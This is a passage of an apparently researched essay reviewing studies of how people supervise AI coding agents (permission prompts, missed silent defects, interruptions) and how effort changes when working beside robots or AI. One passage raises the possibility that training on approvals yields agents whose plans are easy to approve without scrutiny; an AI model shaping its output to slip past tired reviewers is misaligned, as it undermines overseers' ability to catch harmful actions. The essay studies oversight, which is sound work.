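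Several differences between the experiments could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, with the amount of money or the recipient, while a developer often has to work out what a line of code would do. There were only 18 prompts, so nobody had time to get tired. And more than a third of the prompts should have been refused, whereas one of Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they cannot show which difference matters most. In real use, dangerous commands are probably even rarer than in Anthropic's test.

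Another 35 of Yan's participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. That rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" did not get a prompt to refuse. But even counting the actions that their rules blocked outright, this group stopped only 40% of the actions that went too far.

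Developers know that their attention to permission prompts varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

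Many people deal with this by turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. People choose to work this way, so better concentration would not change it. But the choice isn't always well informed. About 43% of users have a rule that lets the agent run anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action, and some of them may believe they have allowed much less.

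### Finished work that looks right

A developer who ignores the prompts can still examine the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third.

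Before handing in a solution, the programmers had to run a set of automatic checks. The checks missed silent defects but caught visible failures, which a comment explained. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not mean the code met every requirement.

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up the charges on gym members' accounts. The version with a silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would see a balance of 50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect.

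The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was ready.

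Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far the programmers got with each silent defect:

| What the programmer did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

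Nearly everyone checked something. The next line shows by far the biggest drop, because many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, a programmer produced output that exposed the defect and looked at it but didn't understand what it meant.

Not all of this seems to be complacency. Someone who runs three irrelevant tests has made an effort, and telling her to pay more attention may only lead her to run more of them. She needs to know what is likely to go wrong, which takes programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit.

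The improvement in the second round came after the programmers had seen the results of their first three solutions. One said afterwards that an unexpected failure had made him suspect a trap, so he checked more thoroughly. In ordinary work, a developer who misses a silent defect may not hear about it for months, if ever. The first-round figure is therefore probably the better guide to how people behave without feedback, at least on tasks like these. (The tasks varied enormously. Programmers caught 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times.)

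Experienced developers also rely on automatic checks in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of time but fails in the cases that Dissanayake and colleagues constructed. Reading all the code may not be realistic, since 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

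Research on learning about reliability suggests that a visible failure might make people more careful. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If that is right, a single success undid the effect of the failure, much faster than the gradual recovery of trust in the delta rule example.

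But the 9.1% comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Programmers caught about 40% of silent defects when they had not yet met a visible failure in that round. If the failure made them alert and the alertness then wore off, their rate should have returned to about 40%, not fallen to 9%. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and chance probably accounts for some of it.

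### Whether experienced users supervise more efficiently

Someone who approves commands without reading them may still be supervising the agent by watching its output as it works and stopping it when it heads in the wrong direction. That could be a better use of her attention than reading hundreds of requests to list files. On this view, the 97% approval rate reflects competent supervision by people who have learned which prompts matter.

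Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared the usage records of Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. If they had simply stopped paying attention, we would expect them to have interrupted less. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed.

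Surveys partly fit this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. These developers aim for efficient oversight without expecting it to be perfect.

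However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because new users who have to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Turns without pauses for approval can also contain more work, which gives users more to object to. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however the agent is supervised. People who found the agent hard to control may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

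The most common reason people interrupted an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These interruptions are real supervision, but they mainly guard against poor work rather than the risky or destructive actions that permission prompts exist to prevent.

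Interruptions also can't stop every dangerous command, because an agent can delete a folder before the person watching notices the command on the screen. Anthropic estimated, however, that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible. Someone who watches the output can therefore correct most of the mistakes she notices, but she will notice some of the worst too late to stop or undo them.

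Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere, as would be expected if they were saving their attention for where it mattered. The study compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and none of the comparisons suggested that they used more safeguards.

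Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Perhaps some developers knew about an incident because they had caused it. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

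These are self-reports, and people who have thought about the risks may be more honest about how little they read. Still, the reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ration their attention according to the stakes. The tester experiment is also hard to reconcile with it, because an efficient supervisor would stop clearly dangerous commands, though the testers might reply that nothing in a test environment was really at stake. The idea explains well how people steer agents towards the result they want, but the evidence is mostly against it as an explanation of how they guard against rare harm.

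If a glance at a prompt stops a dangerous command only one time in seven, the rule for worthwhile checking may even favour giving up on the prompts. But that is a reason to replace them with a better check, because someone who just stops reading them loses even that small chance of stopping a dangerous command.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the more pessimistic argument that people oversee agents badly and get worse at it by doing it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and its argument has several parts that need separate evidence.

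Complacency starts with overload. Someone using an agent has her own task to finish while she approves the agent's actions, judges whether each is safe and keeps track of a plan that changes as the agent runs. The agent also produces text faster than she can read it. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent explanation is correct, and after enough approval requests she stops checking them closely.

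Bainbridge's point that operators lose practice at the work they may have to take over may also apply to developers who use agents. A developer who delegates her programming has fewer occasions to weigh evidence or work through a problem, and she needs those abilities to judge what the agent has done. Beginners may never acquire them. This loss of skill would be much more serious than fatigue from repeated prompts, because a short break would not reverse it.

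The evidence for overload and fatigue is fairly good. Anthropic's testers did worse when the dangerous command came after many prompts, though the people who saw it late were not the same people who saw it early. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the practitioners said they had grown less careful. Neither finding shows that anyone lost an ability. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny can still object when they have something to judge.

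The data are less informative about the loss of skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with weaker Python skills caught fewer defects, so anything that eroded those skills would presumably make people worse at overseeing agents. But the experiment gives no sign that using agents erodes them. If it did, and if the effect were large, people who used agents heavily should have caught fewer defects than the others, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. The programmers also caught more defects in the second round than in the first. This counts against any claim that overseeing agents always makes people worse at it, although an hour or two in a laboratory, with feedback halfway through, reveals little about what happens over years. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment did say that her coding skills were getting "rusty" because she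 generated everything with AI.

The rise in interruptions also counts somewhat against the pessimistic view. Experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as beginners, which they would not do if they had stopped monitoring it altogether. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that interrupting an agent because it is slow takes little skill, and users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, give them planted errors at intervals, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

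Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents demand much more of people, because a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the work goes along. They also doubt that people have time to adapt when agents keep changing. The first reply is convincing about how hard the job is, but it does not show that people fail to get better at it. The second-round results suggest that they can improve when someone tells them what they missed.

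Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If they count approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans and summaries are easy to approve without careful checking. Those agents would in turn make it harder for people to stay critical. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

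The tester experiment suggests that approvals would be a weak training signal. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every safe command, they would have been only about 1.16 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. Nearly all the useful information would come from refusals, and Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts.

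## Effort when a machine does the same job

A developer who approves a command without reading it saves some effort, but the approval doesn't show how hard she would have worked without the agent. Loafing means working less hard with the agent than without it, and people can also work harder with one. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when someone else is present, and Riether and colleagues found in 2012 that a robot's presence had a similar effect.

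### When effort seems worth making

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams explained loafing in 1993 with what they called the collective effort model. On this account, people work hard in a group to the extent that they expect the work to lead to something they value. A person may hold back because her effort would not change the group's result, because she does not care about the result, or because nobody could tell her part from anyone else's. As a formula (a simplification, and not the one Karau and Williams used):

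reason to try = (effect of effort on the group's result × value of that result) + (visibility of one's own part × value of being judged well)

How much a person's effort improves the result depends on how good the machine partner is and whether its work duplicates the person's. The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues used 320 images containing 96 defects, so an inspector working alone could find about three defects in every ten images. The robot marked 91 of the 96, leaving the inspector who worked after it one unmarked defect for every 64 images. Searching an image carefully therefore added about a nineteenth as much to the team's result as it would have added without the robot.

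A human colleague as reliable as the machine makes a person's own checking just as redundant, and people do loaf in that situation. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

It is harder to say how a machine partner affects the value of the result. A robot gains nothing when the team does well, so someone who works partly for a partner's sake loses that reason to try. But a cracked capacitor harms the customer equally whoever was supposed to find it, so someone who cares about the customer still has a reason to try.

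Working with a machine could make a person's effort more or less visible. A robot doesn't form an opinion of a lazy colleague, so Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, expected people to loaf more with a robot than with a person. But in a team of one person and one machine, a manager can blame only the person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and at 40.8 when it was human. The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and people who feel more responsible don't necessarily try harder. Still, if people had simply passed responsibility to the machine, they would have rated their own lower with an AI teammate.

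### Inspecting boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42, of whom 22 worked alone and 20 after the robot. Everyone first watched Panda, an industrial robot arm, move a webcam over a tray of circuit boards. The researchers staged this inspection and decided what the robot would mark. The students then sat behind a partition, where they could hear the robot working, and searched images of boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board the student uncovered and how long it took.

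The task lasted about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback. On average, students in both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board. Both groups sped up, from about 19 seconds an image to about 11. Both said afterwards that they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Yet students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

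This result is less certain than it seems. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. That choice is defensible because Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction and preregistered the study, but a two-sided test would have put the value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Scores were also based on only five defects, which is very few. They varied much more among the students who worked after the robot (standard deviation 1.6, against 0.9 for the others), so a few people who missed most of the defects may account for much of the gap.

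### What the second check is worth

If the result holds, it matters a lot for double checking. The robot missed 5.2% of all defects, and the students checking after it missed 34% of those, so 5.2% × 34% = 1.8% of all defects got past both. People working alone missed 16% of the same five defects. If the students working with the robot had searched as well as people working alone, 5.2% × 16% = 0.8% would have got past both.

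| Who inspects | Missed out of 10,000 defects |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 2,000 |
| Robot alone | 520 |
| Robot, then a person who found 3.3 of its five misses | 177 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as those working alone | 83 |

The team still does far better than a person alone, and about three times better than the robot alone. But if a factory manager tests the robot and the inspector separately, multiplies their error rates and promises her customers the last figure in the table, she will deliver more than twice as many defects as she promised. She also won't save any labour if her inspectors behave like the students, who spent as long on each image after the robot had checked it as they did when working alone.

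Inspectors in real factories may catch fewer of a robot's misses than people did in the experiment, even if they pay full attention. Cymek and colleagues chose the five defects the robot would miss, and people working alone found those about as easily as the rest (84% against 80%). A real camera system will probably miss the faintest cracks, which people also struggle to see. Onnasch, in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, adds that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, though the experiment did not test this.

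### Loafing or complacency

The students who worked after the robot noticed less than those who worked alone, but they put in as much measurable effort and uncovered nearly the whole board. Neither label therefore fits them well, and the two remain competing guesses about why they noticed less.

The usual account of complacency, that attention moves to competing manual work, does not fit the students well because they had no other work. In the second flight-simulation experiment, people with a single task caught failures very well. This is some evidence against complacency in the students, although they worked for about 90 minutes and the people in the simulation worked in 30-minute sessions.

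To distinguish complacency from loafing, an experiment could keep the robot's marks and record the same and change only whether results are credited to the team or to the individual inspector. Researchers would tell one group that the robot's finds and their own go into a single team score. They would tell the other group that the marks are just an aid and that each inspector gets a personal score for the robot's misses that she catches. Changing the robot's reliability would be less informative because both accounts predict that inspectors miss more when they check after a better robot. A complacent inspector expects the robot not to fail, and a loafing one expects her own search to add nothing.

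If people with a personal score still missed as many defects, it would be hard to blame loafing, because their own work would be fully visible. If they missed fewer, the reason would be less clear, since a personal score also gives a complacent inspector a reason to look harder. It would help to add a group that saw the same marks but believed a human colleague had made them. Cymek and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment cannot show whether a robot makes people less attentive than a person would.

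The red marks themselves may also have caused some of the drop in performance. Marks draw the eye, and students probably spent part of their time on a marked board confirming what the robot had found. If so, they spent less time looking for anything new, even though total search times were equal.

Some researchers merge automation bias with working less hard in a team. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindless adherence to a machine's recommendations. This is closer to automation bias than to working less hard in a team, and someone can do it while working alone.

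### When the machine's work adds to one's own

Onnasch and Panayotidis used a task in which the robot's work did not duplicate the person's. Participants packed cotton balls of particular colours into gift bags for six minutes at a time, alongside a human or robot partner doing the same. The partners either worked separately or put their bags into a shared box and knew they would be evaluated together. People filled as many bags and made as few mistakes in every condition, but they reported the least effort when they shared a box with the robot.

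This is nearly the opposite of the circuit-board result, in which people reported high effort and performed worse. The collective effort model suggests that output held up because every bag a person fills adds one to the total, no matter how many the robot fills. Sharing a box makes it harder to see who filled what, but this apparently did not slow anyone down. Onnasch and Panayotidis considered two other explanations: their performance measures may have been too crude, or participants may hardly have felt part of a team.

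Studies of AI systems in knowledge work are also mixed. In a series of experiments reported in *Idle Minds*, Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of AI on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and with people's confidence in their own knowledge. The second condition is consistent with the model, because someone who doubts she knows anything useful has little reason to think her effort will change the result.

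Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, put 28 people into seven groups of four for a brainstorming task with a chatbot. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. A study of seven groups is too small to rule out a moderate increase, but it does show that people don't always loaf when a machine can produce ideas instantly.

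The way an interface presents the AI may also affect effort. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared several ways of placing an AI agent in a discussion between two people. The discussant with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the AI appeared as an equal participant than when it appeared at the edge of the conversation. The discussant with more flexible preferences reported no difference. Both results are self-reported, and the first only just reached significance.

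A team can also do worse with a machine for reasons other than loafing. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024) describes an experiment in which 110 pairs played 12 rounds of a cooking video game. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with an AI player. Those teams then collected three fewer ingredients on average than the pairs that stayed together, although the AI was better at the game than people were. *Super Mario Meets AI*, the research paper on the experiment, reports that after the replacement people put in less effort, coordination failures increased, and trust fell. The people who got an AI partner had also lost a familiar one, so the difference in ingredients can't be attributed to loafing alone.

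### Covering for a teammate

Besides deciding how hard to work at their own part, people may have to decide whether to do someone else's. *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which each team member was responsible for one segment of a task but could see the others' segments and step in. All the teammates were controlled by programs that behaved identically throughout, but some participants saw them labelled as artificial, while others saw human-like cues.

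Participants did about a third less work on their teammates' behalf when the teammates seemed human. If covering for a teammate counts as cooperation, this is the opposite of the machine penalty, in which people cooperate less with machines than with humans. It also goes against the expectation that people make less effort for a partner who cannot judge them.

Because the teammates behaved identically, a participant's help did the same good in either case. The difference must therefore lie in how much the participant benefited from helping. Money probably doesn't explain it, since the difference appeared both when participants received a fixed payment and when teams competed. Getu and colleagues propose that people get less non-monetary benefit from helping a teammate they perceive as human.

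They do not establish where that benefit comes from. Perhaps people expect a human to look after her own segment, and feel that she ought to, while nobody blames a program for falling behind. Perhaps it also seems rude to take over a person's work. Either way, the finding is about filling gaps that a teammate leaves. A person could readily cover for a struggling program and still search less carefully after a program that hardly ever fails. (Contributing money to a common fund is a different decision again, because the money leaves the contributor's own pocket.)

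### Being left something worth doing

The collective effort model treats contributing mainly as a means to a result, but people also seem to value contributing for its own sake. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which they and an AI agent earned points for a team score by catching moving targets of different values. Each participant tried two of five agents and chose a favourite, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, in either order.

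Mayer and colleagues tested an agent called Ignorant, which planned the best route for itself regardless of which target the person was chasing. It scored more points than any other agent, and people scored the fewest when they played with it. People chose it in only 20% of pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when targets were plentiful. Another agent, Omit, planned the same way but left alone any target the person was about to catch. Teams with Omit scored about as well as teams with Ignorant, and people chose Omit more than 60% of the time.

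The gap between the two players' scores predicted which agent a person would choose, but the scores themselves did not reliably predict it. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, the most popular agent was Bottom-Feeder, which went for the least valuable targets and left the more valuable ones to the person. When there were plenty of targets for both, its popularity fell from 67% to 44%, perhaps because people could see it wasting time.

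These are preferences, and Mayer and colleagues did not test whether people tried harder with the agents they liked. Participants also received a flat five dollars, so choosing an agent that scored fewer points did not reduce their pay. The study does suggest that when a very capable agent takes the best work, a person can lose two reasons for effort, because they have less to add to the result and the remaining work is less satisfying.

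### Recruiters with better and worse advice

If people try less when a machine leaves them less to do, improving the machine could make the team perform worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this idea formally, using a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. She can accept the AI's assessment at no cost, or investigate at a cost *C* and be certain of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she investigates only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than *C*.

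Suppose that *C*, the effort of investigating a candidate, is 0.1. If she accepted every assessment from an AI that is right 80% of the time, she would be wrong in 20% of cases. She therefore investigates every candidate, makes no mistakes and gets a payoff of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the AI is right 92% of the time, investigating would gain her only 0.08, which is less than *C*, so she accepts every assessment. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, while her payoff rises from 0.9 to 0.92.

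The worker's employer gets worse decisions after buying a better AI, but this outcome depends on the assumption that investigating always produces the right answer. If she were right only 85% of the time after investigating, her employer would want her to accept the better AI's assessments.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise using it, with feedback, before the 32 applications that counted. The results below come from his regression estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

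| Recruiters' assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua takes the difference as evidence that good advice makes people less attentive. But loafing means putting in less effort than when working alone, so the more natural reading is that the worse AI made people slow down.

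The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions is also doubtful. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua bases the claim on a second measure, a ten-point scale that gave recruiters more credit for correct decisions they were confident about. On that scale, recruiters with the worse AI did better, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

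Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters, if anything, intervened too much. Those with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations, but they lowered that to 74% by overruling it. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His objection is strong for this experiment, where recruiters without help were right less often than either AI. It is weaker where people have information the machine lacks, which is the situation Dell'Acqua has in mind when he argues for keeping them engaged.

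Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the number. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected them more than the difference between 85% and 75%. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

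It is unclear how the recruiters used the extra ten seconds. They had to click to open each part of an application, and those with the worse AI made about eight clicks per candidate, much the same as everyone else. They do not seem to have read much more of each application, so they may have spent the time deciding whether to trust the AI.

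## Contributions to a common fund when machines contribute too

When a machine pays into a common fund, whether a person should change her own contribution depends on the rules of the fund.

In the linear public goods game, each token contributed returns the same amount to its giver whatever the machines contribute (0.4 in the earlier example with a multiplier of 1.6), so a person who only wants to earn as much as possible has no reason to respond to them. Someone who gives less because of a machine may, for example, think that nobody owes it anything or expect the other people to give less.

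In a threshold game, the group benefits only if its contributions reach a fixed total. If the machines have already covered the total, a person who adds more achieves nothing. If they leave a gap that she can fill, her contribution may decide the outcome for everyone. If the gap is too big for the people to fill, their contributions also achieve nothing.

### The collective-risk dilemma

The collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game in which players pay to avoid a loss, and researchers use it as a simple model of problems such as climate change. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players each start with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 units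 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

A player who gives 2 units in every round pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, and keeps the other 20. But suppose three of the six players are agents that give 4 units in every round. Together they contribute 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 units, which is the whole target, so the three people can each keep all 40. Less generous agents change the calculation:

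| Each agent gives per round | People must provide | Each person's payoff if they share this equally | A person's expected payoff if she alone gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 4 |

When the agents give 2 units, a person who pays her share keeps 20, while a person who pays nothing keeps her 40 only one time in ten. When the agents give nothing, the people can reach the target only by paying in everything they have, which leaves them with nothing. In general, a player who cares only about her expected payoff should cover the shortfall left by the other five if it is less than 36 units, because she then keeps more than the 4 units she could expect from paying nothing.

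Real players don't know in advance how big the gap will be. They watch it shrink from round to round, so each has a reason to wait in case somebody else fills it. But if nobody contributes in the first five rounds, all six must give the maximum in every remaining round to reach 120.

### Three people and three agents

Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who had first described their experiment in a 2021 preprint, ran it in Brussels, mostly with university students. They compared four kinds of group:

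| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Six agents, each chosen by a participant | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents, each programmed by a participant | 8 | 7 (88%) |

The agents in the mixed groups came from successful groups of programmed agents, and the researchers hoped these agents would nudge people into cooperating. Participants knew that their group included agents that people had designed, but not which players were agents. The mixed groups succeeded about as often as the all-human groups. With so few groups, however, the true success rates could differ by as much as 35 percentage points in either direction.

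Most people in both kinds of group began by giving 2 units, but their later contributions differed. People in successful mixed groups gave 4 units more often than people in successful all-human groups, and also gave 0 units more often. More players in the mixed groups ended up well above or below the equal share of 20. An average would hide this because generous and selfish responses partly cancel out.

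In successful mixed groups, the agents gave 8.48% more than the people. In a group that collected exactly 120 units, the agents would have given about 62 and the people about 58, a difference of 1.6 units per player. People may therefore have left slightly more of the cost to the agents, but they still gave nearly half. It is hard to tell who was responding to whom, because many participants had programmed their agents to give more when others gave less.

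After the game, participants said whether they thought the people or the agents had contributed more. In the five groups that failed, 12 of the 15 participants said the people had, although the agents had given slightly more. In the successful groups, 16 of 33 said the same. Fernández Domingos and colleagues see this as a general bias against artificial agents. The answers from the failed groups fit that reading, but the nearly even split in the successful groups suggests that people may mostly be looking for someone to blame after a failure.

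### Leaving the game to an agent

In the other two versions, participants made a single decision before the game and then watched an agent play with their money. Some chose from five agents, which they knew only by letters. Three gave the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). A compensating agent gave only if the other players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and a reciprocating agent gave only if they had given 10 or more. Participants picked the agent that always gave 4 and the reciprocating agent more often than a model of earlier human play predicted, and less often picked the one that gave nothing.

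Others programmed their own agent, setting its first contribution and how it would respond to what the rest of the group gave. About 41% of them built a compensating agent, most often one that gave 4 units when the others gave too little. Another 31% built one that always gave 2 units, 10% built a reciprocating agent, and 8% built one that never gave anything.

A person who plays round by round may give up on the group when she sees others contribute nothing, but she can't change her plan once she has handed the game to an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues therefore suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, which holds people to a plan they made before they saw what others contributed. They also mention a study of fairness by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who wrote down their choices for every situation in advance behaved like people who programmed an agent. This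 suggests that deciding in advance matters more than having a machine carry out the decision.

The percentages make the evidence that delegation helps look stronger than it is. There were only 12 all-human groups, so two more successes would have raised their success rate to 83%. Those groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play for themselves or through an agent. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, though more of those who had programmed an agent would delegate again. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied programmed agents again in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*.

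The results from the delegation groups cannot show whether generous machines crowd out human giving, because every agent in those groups was spending a participant's money. Only the mixed groups had machines that contributed alongside people.

### What players would do if they cared only about money

In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a simulation with no human participants to study mixed groups. The simulated players stood in for people and learned by copying others who had earned more.

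In a single round, each of six players contributes either a tenth of their endowment or nothing. If fewer than a minimum number contribute, everyone risks losing everything. Some players are agents that contribute with a set probability and never learn. The others come from a population of 100 adaptive players. From time to time, an adaptive player compares earnings with another player who made the opposite choice, and is more likely to switch the more that player has earned.

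A contribution helps the contributor only when it is decisive, meaning that the group has exactly one contributor too few without it:

gain from contributing = (chance of being decisive × risk of loss × endowment) − cost of contributing

With a 90% risk and a cost of a tenth of the endowment, contributing pays if the chance of being decisive is above 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. Generous agents can push that chance either way. Suppose each of the other people contributes with a probability of 30%. One person's chance of being decisive is then:

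| Group | Three contributors needed | Five contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 31% | 3% |
| Three people and three agents that always contribute | 0% | 42% |

When the group needs three contributors, the agents meet the target and the people have no reason to pay. When it needs five, six people without agents would probably fail and might as well keep their money, but agents make the target attainable. In the simulation, adaptive players likewise stopped contributing when agents that always contributed could meet the target alone, and they contributed more when such agents made a difficult target attainable. When the agents never contributed, adaptive players made up for them if they could.

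In a longer paper with the same title, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) also looked at how often groups succeeded. When the risk of loss was low, few players contributed anyway, and cooperative agents helped. When the risk was high, agents could make groups less successful, because adaptive players cut their contributions by more than the agents added. Adding agents to a team that was too small to reach the target always helped, as long as the agents sometimes contributed.

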